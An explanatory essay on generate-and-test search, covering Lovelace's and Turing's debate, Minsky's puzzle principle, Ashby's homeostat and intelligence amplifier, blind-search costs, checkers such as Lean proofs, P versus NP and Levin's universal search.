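# Generate-and-test search: can a generator and a checker solve problems their designer does not understand?

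## Generators, checkers and what it means to exceed the designer

Generate-and-test search solves problems by machine. One procedure produces possible solutions and another checks each of them until one passes. Researchers have used the method to design circuits and to train programs that play games. More recently they have used language models, text-producing programs trained on very large amounts of text, to supply the possible solutions in searches for software and mathematical proofs.

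The method interests philosophers as well as engineers because the person who sets it up only has to recognise a solution, not know how to find one. People therefore seem able to build machines that solve problems they could not solve themselves, though how far this is true depends on how long the search takes, how reliable the checking is, and what "could not" means.

A *candidate* is a proposed solution, such as a number, a circuit, a program or a proof. The *generator* produces candidates. It can be a random source, a list that a machine works through in order, or a language model. The *checker* is the automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. Depending on the field, researchers also call it a verifier, an evaluator, a fitness function or a reward. The *designer* is the person or group who builds the generator and the checker.

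### Factoring 8,051

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 that gave entrants five minutes to factor 8,051, or write it as a product of smaller whole numbers. Pomerance was sure there was time to try every possible divisor up to about 90, but suspected a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. Pomerance then went back to dividing, but too late to solve the problem.

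Suppose a designer who can multiply but has no method for factoring uses a machine to factor 8,051. The generator counts upward from 2. For each candidate, the checker tests whether some whole number times the candidate equals 8,051, either by division or by running through the candidate's multiples until they reach or pass 8,051. The first 81 candidates fail. The next is 83, and 83 × 97 = 8,051. The search would never have had to go past 89, because two factors of 90 or more have a product of at least 8,100.

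This is a *blind generator*, because being a solution does not make 83 more likely to come up. The checker is *all-or-nothing*, which means it reports only whether a candidate solves the problem. Reporting the remainders would not help guide the search, since 2, 5, 7 and 23 all leave a remainder of 1, the smallest a wrong candidate can leave, and none of them is close to 83.

The trick Pomerance missed was to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A machine that started from the first square above 8,051 and checked whether the difference was also a square would succeed at its first attempt. It would have an *informed generator*, one that uses prior knowledge or earlier results to make good candidates more likely. But as Pomerance points out, the trick works well only for the small fraction of numbers that have a divisor near their square root.

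### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The classic reason for doubting that the counting machine has done anything its designer could not comes from Ada Lovelace. In the early 1840s, she wrote a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She denied that the engine could originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." The counting machine likewise did what its designer ordered it to do, which was to count, check and stop.

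Lovelace's position was more careful than the slogan based on it. In the same notes, she grants that the engine could compute results nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations to go through. A machine that prints an unfamiliar number is therefore no counterexample, because she required the designer to know the procedure, not the result.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who had set out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, answered this line of thought twice. In a 1948 report on intelligent machinery, he compared it to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. A teacher may be pleased that the teaching worked, and may have foreseen in outline what the pupil would do, without having a claim to the results.

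Turing (1950) considered several versions of the objection. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what they were taught. He rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, because machines surprised him all the time. He admitted that this was mostly because he calculated hurriedly, and he did not expect his reply to silence a critic, who could say that the surprise came from a creative act by the observer and was no credit to the machine.

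Someone can know a fact without knowing all its consequences. Turing's explanation for why the objection is tempting is that people assume the consequences come to mind along with the fact. For example, the factors of 8,051 follow from the number itself and the rules of multiplication, but a designer who knows both still doesn't know the factors. Working them out takes effort, and a machine can do that work.

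Turing's last reply concerned machines that learn. In ordinary computing, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict some of its behaviour. Such a machine's designer lacks even the detailed series of operations that Lovelace had in mind.

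The objection is still literally true, because every program carries out its instructions, but it now places few limits on what a machine can do. Telling a machine to search takes far less knowledge than telling it how to carry out a solution, and the objection seems strong only because it treats the two as the same. In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby went further and argued that a machine can select better than its maker.

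### The puzzle principle

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that people can program a computer to solve any problem by trial and error, without knowing in advance how to solve it, provided they have a way to recognise when it is solved. He called this the puzzle principle and described it in *The Puzzle Principle*, a short chapter of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. His example is a machine that has to bridge a stream with boards and nails. An efficient program would place each board according to a plan, but only someone who already knew how to build a bridge could write that program. The alternative is to combine a generator that produces every possible arrangement of boards and nails with a checker that tests whether each arrangement spans the stream. The generator is easy to write because its arrangements don't have to make sense.

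Minsky meant that this is possible in principle, and he immediately added that it is rarely practical because there are far too many arrangements to try.

Turing had already described a search of this kind in 1950, for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that starts at 51 and counts upward reaches the answer, 81, on its 31st try. It can also pick numbers at random. Random picking needs no record of earlier tries, but it repeats some of them. Counting avoids the repeats but can spend a long time in a stretch that contains no solutions. Turing thought the random method was probably better for learning machines, where many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher. Neither method uses any knowledge of digit sums beyond what the check needs.

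In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first problem-solving programs, built the same division into their definition of a problem. They held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and that solving it means using the generator to produce something that passes the test. They offered this as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for what they do not know, or recognise it if they find it. Someone with a test can recognise a solution without already knowing it.

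A simple test for a solution also doesn't provide a good way to generate one. Chess has a simple test for a won position, checkmate, but Newell and Simon observed that nobody had a generator that produced winning strategies directly. Programs had to generate legal moves and evaluate them, which was laborious and often gave wrong results.

Their definition also covers cases that hardly look like search. To solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15, a program could substitute one number after another until both sides were equal. It could also subtract 2x from both sides, then 3, then divide by 3, and arrive at x = 4 without producing a wrong candidate. Newell and Simon counted both as generating and testing. The second generator has part of the test built into it, since every step preserves the equation's solution and moves the expression closer to the required form. Blind guessing and skilled calculation therefore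 differ only in degree, according to how much knowledge is built into the generator.

### Three ways to exceed the designer

"Beyond the designer's understanding" can mean at least three things, and arguments about machine creativity tend to slide between them.

1. The answer is unknown: before the machine finds the solution, the designer does not know what it is.
2. The method is missing: the designer has no procedure for getting from the problem to the solution, apart from trying candidates.
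3. The explanation is missing: even with the solution in hand, the designer cannot say why it works.

People often don't know an answer but do know how to find it. Almost nobody knows the sum of two given 900-digit numbers, but anyone who learned addition at school can work it out. A machine that does the sum saves them time, which Lovelace would have accepted that a machine could do.

The designer of the factoring machine lacks a method as well as the answer. Trying every number is itself a method, and the designer knew it, so the definition above has to exclude search. The exclusion is reasonable because search works on any problem with a checker and a list of candidates, so knowing how to do it shows no understanding of factoring in particular. Whether a method is missing also depends on the designer. Someone who knows the difference-of-squares trick has a method for factoring 8,051, so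 for that person the same machine, running the same search, would supply only the unknown answer.

The factoring machine's designer can explain everything it produces. Anyone who can multiply can fully understand why 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051.

Examples of a missing explanation come from larger results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's language model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that the accompanying account of them might make no sense. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann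 Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof. An explanation can be missing for a few months or for good, but people can study a correct proof in the meantime.

### Four kinds of checker

The puzzle principle depends on being able to recognise a solution, which is sometimes the hard part. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Checks that are practical to run can still vary widely in quality.

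The best case is a *certificate*, evidence supplied with a candidate that lets a checker establish its correctness exactly and with little computation. If the check succeeds, the answer is right however unreliable the generator is. A pair of factors is its own certificate. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Pomerance points out that if a factoring method ends by producing a factor, the factor is easy to check, so the designer can get by without proving that the method works in general.

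Mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean can have the same property, because a small program called the kernel checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. This is how a proof of 17 million lines could be certain before anyone understood it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, ran Alpöge's files through several independent checkers and certified the result within about a day. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the claim at the top of the file, so the reviewers also had to confirm that this claim was the Riemann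 hypothesis, which they did by matching it against the statement already in Mathlib.

In other problems, candidates are only better or worse, and a checker can give each one a numerical score. Wei's example, which Google gave to its AlphaEvolve system, is to find the smallest hexagon that 11 unit hexagons will fit inside. The score is the size of the outer hexagon. A checker that gives credit for partial success in this way is a *graded checker*. It lets a search keep the better of two imperfect packings and try to improve it. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a smaller hexagon could hold all 11.

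The usual checker for software is a finite set of tests, which run the candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, notes that language models can now write many of these tests, but that larger systems can be verified this way only "to an extent". This is because a wrong program can still pass its tests. For example, a factoring program that always prints 83 will pass a test suite whose only input is 8,051. This is a *false pass*, a wrong candidate that the checker accepts. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a case that shows how tests differ from certificates. A general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used data-compression library, into Lean. The converted code first passed the test suite, which covered only the inputs somebody had thought to include. The system then proved the code correct for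 every possible input.

Where no formula or test captures what the designer wants, the checker has to be a judge. This may be a person, which stretches the definition of a checker as automatic, or a model trained on people's verdicts to imitate them at scale. Turing described the human version in 1950. An experimenter would try one "child machine" after another, and the experimenter's judgment would play the part of natural selection. Expert judges can catch many errors. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten in the organisers' own trials, and that only two survived expert review. But expert verdicts also shift. OpenAI entered its own proofs, and its count of those likely to be correct,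 based on specialists' feedback, moved between five and six. Other mathematicians then found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

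## Ashby's argument that a machine can select better than its maker

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early contributor to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In March 1952 he spoke at one of the Macy conferences, where engineers, mathematicians and psychologists discussed the new field. One of his topics was whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and he published a paper on it that year. He gave the fullest version of his argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he set out to show that people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect.

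Ashby argues that a random source produces every answer sooner or later, and that intelligence is the ability to select the right one. A designer can select in two stages, by choosing a device that then chooses the answer. The device can choose from a far larger set than the designer did, so it can be the better selector.

### Random sources and appropriate selection

Ashby's example of an answer is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which a child might doodle by accident. It has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so a code of about 73 binary digits can represent any of them. Ashby then treated air as a random source, with each left or right turn a molecule makes after a collision standing for one binary digit. He calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the code for the equation more than 100,000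 times a second.

The figure is about right. A cubic centimetre of air holds about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules, and each collides several billion times a second. These collisions produce more than 10²⁹ digits a second, or over 10²⁷ strings of 73 digits. About one string in 10²² is the equation.

The air spells out cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often, and the child will doodle that too. After learning some mathematics, the child stops writing the false versions and so becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby concluded that people admire geniuses for producing new ideas when they should admire them for discarding the bad ones, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can generate new ideas in any quantity. He saw the same ability in intelligence tests, where a child has to pick the right word out of all possible words, and in survival, where an animal has to find the few behaviors that keep it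 fed and watered.

The definition of problem solving as selection is hard to refute, because any answer is one of the answers somebody could have given. *Volume 19 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, which he began in 1954, gives the simplest version, that solving a problem is finding an element in a set. The definition doesn't specify how anyone finds the element, so a mathematician who writes down the equation at the first attempt and a machine that tests strings one by one have both selected it from 2⁷³ strings. Ashby's argument requires only that whatever reliably picks correct answers out of a large set is solving problems, however it does so.

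### Selecting in two stages

Ashby expected a critic to reply that a device can select only what its designer built it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. This is close to Lovelace's objection, and Ashby thought it plausible enough to deserve a careful answer.

A medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys might have said that a machine worked by one man could not give out more work than he put in. Ashby compared this to the claim that a machine cannot select better than its maker. Yet a single stoker can keep all the wheels of a factory turning by shovelling coal. He uses a little energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the coal releases much more as it burns. The gain is possible because the two stages have separate supplies of energy.

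Selection can work the same way. A gardener selects only a sieve, which then separates all the stones from the soil. The directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff.

Ashby measured the gain in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and choosing one item from N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. He imagined needing a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Deciding on Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number, selecting the same plumber from a directory of 50,000 numbers, which takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits.

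The extra 14.6 bits come from the directory, which somebody else compiled and which corresponds to the coal. Without its list of names and numbers, Ashby would have had to tell the secretary the number, and there would have been no gain. He makes the same point in his journal, where he notes that briefing a deputy takes the same capacity as doing the job oneself. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification*, a short dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, applies the point to chess. A computer can be no better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves, but it can become better if it works out further alternatives and records what succeeded. For two stages to produce a gain, the second must therefore draw on something that the designer did not supply item by item.

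The number of bits also depends on which alternatives an observer counts. With a pocket address book of 50 entries, the secretary would have made a 5.6-bit selection and reached the same plumber. Ashby accepted this. In an exercise for students, he asked how much design goes into a penny stamp, treated first as 15,000 printed dots with ten possible intensities each, and then as the Queen's choice from three sketches. The answers are nearly 50,000 bits and 1.6 bits. Bits therefore measure how far a selector narrowed a particular set, so they can't show that a machine is cleverer than its maker unless both faced the same alternatives.

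### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a machine that selected in this way, which he called the homeostat. Time's *The Thinking Machine* described it as a black device at a mental hospital near Gloucester that looked like four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each like a compass needle.

Each magnet's movement affected the others. Some settings of the connections made the magnets return to the centre after a push, and others made them swing further and further away. According to the website Strix Research, an operator could adjust 32 of these settings by hand. Ashby then used four stepping switches with 25 positions each to control some of them, which gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. In his 1956 paper he put the number at about 300,000. He took the values for the settings from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet moved too far from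 the centre, a relay closed and a switch moved to its next position. The switches kept moving until the magnets were stable.

Each combination of switch positions is a candidate, the switches are the generator, and the relays are an all-or-nothing checker. Ashby had not worked out which combinations would be stable. He provided a random collection and left the selection to the machine.

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An automatic pilot keeps a plane level if an engineer correctly connects it to the ailerons, the hinged flaps that control roll. If the connections are reversed, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected in reverse would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing deviation would trigger its switches, which would keep changing the connections until one set brought the plane level.

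This was a thought experiment, but Ashby ran similar tests on the real machine. In one, he started with three interacting units that were stable together, then joined two of their magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, and its switches moved until they reached values that kept it stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new values worked only when the magnets were joined. In another test, he reversed the effect of the second unit on the third. The switches then moved to a setting that reversed the effect of the first unit on the second, which made up for the change.

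The fibre test is the better evidence for Ashby's argument, because the homeostat corrected for a complication he had not thought of until after he built it. It was still a very modest problem-solver. It found a stable setting that was not known in advance, but an engineer could have calculated one from the equations for its four magnets. Ashby expected the machine's advantage to grow with the size of the system. To make an ordinary system of a thousand variables stable, someone has to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly. By his count, a designer who used the homeostat's principle would have to specify only about six things.

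### What the theorem guarantees

The 1956 paper states the principle as a theorem. In simplified notation, let x be the state of the system that the designer wants to control, and let c be its current settings. At each time step, x changes in a way that depends on c. If x meets the designer's condition, c stays the same. Otherwise, a source of variation changes c. The theorem is that if x and c both stop changing for good, then x meets the condition.

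If x failed the condition, the next step would change c, so the system would not have settled. Therefore, if the system settles, x meets the condition.

Ashby wrote that this solved his problem in principle, and that systems of this kind "are not bounded by the powers of their designers". The theorem shows that the designer doesn't need to know the answer, since the proof doesn't depend on what the designer knows. But nearly all the difficulty of a problem lies in meeting the theorem's conditions.

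One requirement is that a solution exists. In *Design for a Brain* Ashby quoted the zoologist Herbert Jennings on Stentor, a single-celled pond animal. When Jennings sent a cloud of irritating particles towards it, the animal bent aside, then briefly reversed the current of water it uses to feed, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Jennings concluded that an organism keeps changing its behaviour until it reaches a condition that relieves it, "provided such a condition exists". The same proviso applies to the homeostat. If no combination of its switch settings is stable, the switches will never stop moving.

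A system may also fail to settle when a solution does exist. Ashby believed that isolated systems naturally run towards equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who admires his work, calls this an overstatement in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, because some chaotic systems move through almost all their possible states without coming to rest. Drawing settings from a random source avoids this problem in simple cases. If each new setting has the same chance p of working, the chance that n settings in a row fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the average wait is 1/p settings, and the theorem does not limit how long that can be.

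The theorem also does not establish whether the condition is a good one. Ashby hoped to apply the method to a whole economy, with low unemployment, little violent crime and a minimum family income as the condition. A society could meet all three requirements and still be one nobody wanted.

Ashby devoted the second half of the paper to the problem of time. If a solution has many parts and a machine has to try every combination, the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ashby argued that this is an upper limit and that real problems usually have some structure to exploit, most of all when a machine can settle each part separately. In his example, 40 squares of a grid count as solutions. If they lie at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials on average to find one. If the searcher knows from experience that they lie in certain quarters of the grid, it can move to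 another quarter after two failures in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4.

Ashby used information theory to find the lower limit. The quickest way to pick one item from N is to ask questions that each rule out half of the remaining items, which takes about log₂ N questions. Sixteen are enough for a directory of 50,000 numbers. This works only if something can answer questions about whole groups, such as whether the right number is in the first half of the book. The checker in the factoring example can't do that because it tests one number at a time. Ashby therefore claimed only that the exponential estimate was not enough to discredit the method, and that the possibility that it could work was "still open".

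### Whether the randomness matters

Engineers at the Macy conference questioned the role Ashby gave to chance. Jerome Wiesner argued that a machine that went through the possibilities systematically would do just as well, and Julian Bigelow said that noise adds no information. In 1958 Minsky, who later named the puzzle principle, expressed similar doubts when he spoke of seeking "a panacea in chaos".

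Wiesner was right about ordinary searches, and he understated his case. If exactly one of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations works, and each is equally likely to be the one, a machine that tries them in order without repeats needs 195,313 trials on average. A machine that picks at random and keeps no record needs an average of 390,625, because it repeats combinations that have already failed.

In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) explains why randomness rarely helps. A random strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies, so its expected result is an average of theirs, and at least one of them does as well or better. Computer scientists once hoped that access to random numbers would make some otherwise intractable problems feasible, but Icard reports that most now expect that it does not.

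One exception is a contest with an opponent who can anticipate a fixed strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. Another is a shortage of memory. A machine with no memory and no source of chance would propose the same failed candidate forever, whereas one that chose at random would eventually try others.

In an example from Icard, a machine watches a series of coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% of the time or 90%. It has only enough memory to hold its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99% until the first tail appears and 90% from then on. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly better than chance after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly produced a tail. A machine that has about a 3% chance of returning to its first guess each time it sees a head is right at least 77% of the time, however long the series lasts.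 The randomness lets it recover from a wrong guess that it doesn't have the memory to correct otherwise.

None of this was essential to the homeostat. Ashby used random numbers to choose the values for its switches, but after that the values were a fixed list, and the switches moved through it one position at a time. The machine would have worked the same way with values from any other source, as long as enough of the combinations were stable.

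Ashby's argument depends on variety that the designer has not filtered. If he had put on the switches only the combinations he expected to work, the machine could only have chosen among his own ideas, and none of them would have allowed for the glass fibre. Random numbers are a convenient way to keep a designer's expectations out of the list. Counting is another, since a machine that counts upward from 2 will reach 83 whether or not anyone considers it promising.

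The designer always filters even this variety by deciding what counts as a candidate. The switches on Ashby's homeostat had 25 positions each, and the machine could not find a setting that was not on them, although Ashby wrote of "inexhaustible" random variation. A filter can also help, because knowledge that correctly rules out candidates saves time. In *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, from 1953, Ashby noted that the brain can do no better than search at random if its environment has no regularities, but can benefit from any that exist.

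### Whether the checker already contains the answer

Bigelow's point leads to a deeper objection. If the noise carries no information about the answer, the information must come from somewhere else, most obviously the checker, which the designer wrote. It seems to follow that the answer was in the machine from the beginning and that the search only brought it out.

In one sense this is true of the factoring machine. In information theory, if a problem fixes its answer, as 8,051 fixes its factors, then no uncertainty about the answer remains once the problem is known, so by that measure the search adds no information.

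But the measure leaves out the work of deriving consequences. For the numbers from 2 to 90, one checker might accept a candidate if it equals 83, and another if it divides 8,051. Both accept only 83. Nobody could have written the first without knowing the answer, but anyone who can multiply could have written the second. The objection is sound for the first checker, where the search returns only what the designer put in. For the second, the designer supplied a description that fits only one number in the range, without knowing which number that was.

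So a checker can determine an answer that nobody can work out from it, just as the product of two 1,000-digit primes determines its factors. Turing similarly argued that knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing all its consequences.

The telephone example shows how much work it can take to find the answer a description implies, even a short one, when the checker can only accept or reject. Suppose the secretary has lost Green's name and can only ring numbers until a plumber called Green picks up. The answer still carries 15.6 bits. The first wrong number rules out one possibility in 50,000, which gives about 0.00003 bits, and on average the secretary will have to make about 25,000 calls.

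The objection fails for a different reason in the case of the homeostat. Its condition, that the magnets should stay near the centre, was the same with and without the glass fibre, but the fibre changed which settings satisfied it, so the checker did not imply the answer. The rest of the information came from the fibre, through its effect on the magnets.

Ashby himself gave this reply to the objection. His 1952 paper took up an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that reprints his papers, Ashby's answer was that a machine that can use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer gave it. Its full designer is then both the person who built it and the environment that supplied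 the information.

The amount of selection can be estimated in bits. Picking one of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations takes at most 18.6 bits, and less if several combinations would do. Ashby's larger example is a thermostat that corrects the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit, so the year's corrections total 36,500 bits. If specifying the thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat selects more than 36 times as much as its designer did. The difference comes from the bath, whose temperature reaches the thermostat directly rather than through the designer.

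Chess, the example in the title of the 1952 paper, is less clear-cut. The rules determine the best move in every position, just as 8,051 determines its factors. A machine that learns by playing against itself therefore gains no information that the rules did not already imply, though learning may save it an enormous amount of calculation. It would gain new information by learning the habits of a particular opponent, which the rules don't determine.

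A critic could still refuse to credit the machine with what it takes from its surroundings, but this did not much trouble Ashby. He compared the basic amplifier to a boy who moves heavy weights by getting his father to lift them. He agreed that the designer of a crane should remember that its power comes from elsewhere. But he thought the people who use the crane to load ships can treat the amplification as real, since they could not load some of the cargo without it.

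## What blind search costs

Ashby admitted that a machine built on his principle might take far too long, and he did not settle whether it would. In the simplest kind of search, the generator is blind and the checker passes or fails each candidate without error. The average number of candidates such a search must test depends almost entirely on how common solutions are.

### Counting the trials

Suppose every candidate has the same chance p of passing, and the generator keeps no record of what it has tried. Let E be the average number of trials needed to find a candidate that passes. The search always makes one trial. With probability 1 − p that trial fails, and the search still needs E more trials on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Individual searches vary widely around this average. When p is small, about 37% of them are still running after 1/p trials, and about 5% after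 3/p.

A generator that never repeats a candidate does a little better. Suppose K of the N candidates are solutions, and the order in which candidates are tried is unrelated to which ones pass. The K solutions then divide the N − K failures into K + 1 runs, some possibly empty. By symmetry, all the runs have the same average length, (N − K)/(K + 1). The search goes through the first run and then makes one more trial, so on average it makes (N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1) trials.

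For a single solution among the homeostat's 390,625 combinations, this gives the 195,313 trials mentioned earlier. Avoiding repeats saves at most about half the trials, and much less when there are many solutions. With nine solutions among 99 candidates, the search takes an average of 10 trials without repeats and 11 with them.

Blind search takes many guesses because N grows so quickly. In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) consider a machine that types at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space. Its target is a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Each extra character in the target multiplies the number of possible strings by 27, but there is still only one solution.

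| Length of target | Possible strings | Average time at a billion trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 0.014 seconds |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 days |
| 15 | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 94,000 years |
| 20 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 trillion years |
| 28 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10²³ years |

Faster computers hardly help. Doubling the speed lets a search cover one more bit in the same time, and each character adds about 4.75 bits, so 1,024 machines working in parallel would extend the target by only about two characters. A quantum computer could in theory cut the number of steps to roughly its square root, but the line from *Hamlet* would still take about 10²⁰ steps, or around 3,000 years at a billion steps a second.

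### Random proteins

The formula 1/p does not contain N, so a blind search through a very large collection can be quick if a large enough fraction of its members are acceptable.

In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 amino acids in random order, and looked for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. Each protein stayed attached to the RNA that encoded it. Brem (2001) explains in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that this made it simpler to read the sequences of the proteins that passed the test. The screen produced four new ATP-binding proteins, which appeared to be unrelated to one another or to any protein in the databases of the time.

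Living things use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, possible chains of this length. The library held about one in 2 × 10⁹¹ of them. The search still worked because binders are common by the standards of the table above. Szostak told ASBMB Today that they occur at a rate "on the order of one in 10¹¹" sequences, which would mean there are about 10⁹³ different binders.

At that rate the library should have held about 60 binders, but only four were found, so either the screen lost most of them or the estimate is somewhat high. The discrepancy matters little for the argument, because even proteins as rare as four in 6 × 10¹² can be found in a test tube. A more serious limit is that binding ATP is easy. The experiment gives no estimate of how rare proteins are that carry out a difficult reaction quickly, and for those 1/p could be far too large for blind search.

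### P versus NP

A blind search uses its checker only to test candidates. If the solutions are equally likely to be anywhere, no order of trials improves on the average of (N + 1)/(K + 1). But a designer can usually read the checker as well as run it. The difference-of-squares trick for 8,051 came from thinking about what a candidate must satisfy to pass the check. P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, is whether there is always a quick way to find a solution when solutions are easy to check.

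"Quick" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes P = NP intuitively as "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable".

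In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines being asked to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer almost no time. But a network of three billion people contains more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one in that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

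The P versus NP question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Two results from that autumn are relevant to the question but do not settle it.

In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to choose true or false for each of n variables so that a formula made of three-variable conditions is true. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ trials. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero, so a better algorithm could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to a power of about n log log n/√(log n) steps, and for large n that power is smaller than any fixed fraction of n. The running time still grows much faster than any polynomial. Computational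 Complexity says the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem and predicts that it will never beat the programs people already use for such formulas.

Then in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that the permanent of a matrix, an easily defined formula, has no short calculation that uses only additions and multiplications. The result does not carry over to P ≠ NP because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Experts disagree about how close it brings a proof of P ≠ NP. Fortnow thinks a proof remains far out of reach, whereas Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, felt for the first time that one might not be far off.

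We would also learn less about practice from an answer to the P versus NP question than its fame suggests. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P and NP could differ while existing programs work well on the cases people care about.

### Levin's optimal algorithm

One algorithm of the too-slow kind is already known. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the mathematician Leonid Levin stated a theorem that every search problem with a quick check has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, up to a constant factor and a small added term for the length of the input. According to *Levin's great discoveries* (2011), he gave no indication of how to construct the algorithm.

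The construction applies generate-and-test to programs instead of answers. It lists all possible programs in some order and runs them in rounds. In round t, each program i from 1 to t runs from the beginning for 2^(t−i) steps, so in round 3 the first three programs get four steps, two steps and one step. Whenever a program prints an answer, the checker tests it, and the search stops if the checker accepts. Most of the programs are nonsense and many would run forever, but the time limits keep them from holding up the search.

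Suppose program a would solve the problem in T steps, including the time to check its output. Let t be the first round in which its allowance, 2^(t−a), is at least T. The program succeeds by the end of that round. Its allowance one round earlier was less than T, so 2ᵗ is less than 2 × 2ᵃ × T. All the programs together use fewer than 2ᵗ steps in round t, and fewer than twice that in all rounds through t. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2ᵃ × T steps.

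The number a is the program's place in the list, which stays the same however large the input becomes. *the best algorithm ever* (2023) draws the consequence for factoring. If any program can factor numbers in polynomial time, then Levin's search also factors them in polynomial time, and anyone can write Levin's search today without knowing which program that is. In the same way, if P = NP, Levin's search already finds the group of 300 friends in polynomial time whenever one exists. (If there is none, it never stops.)

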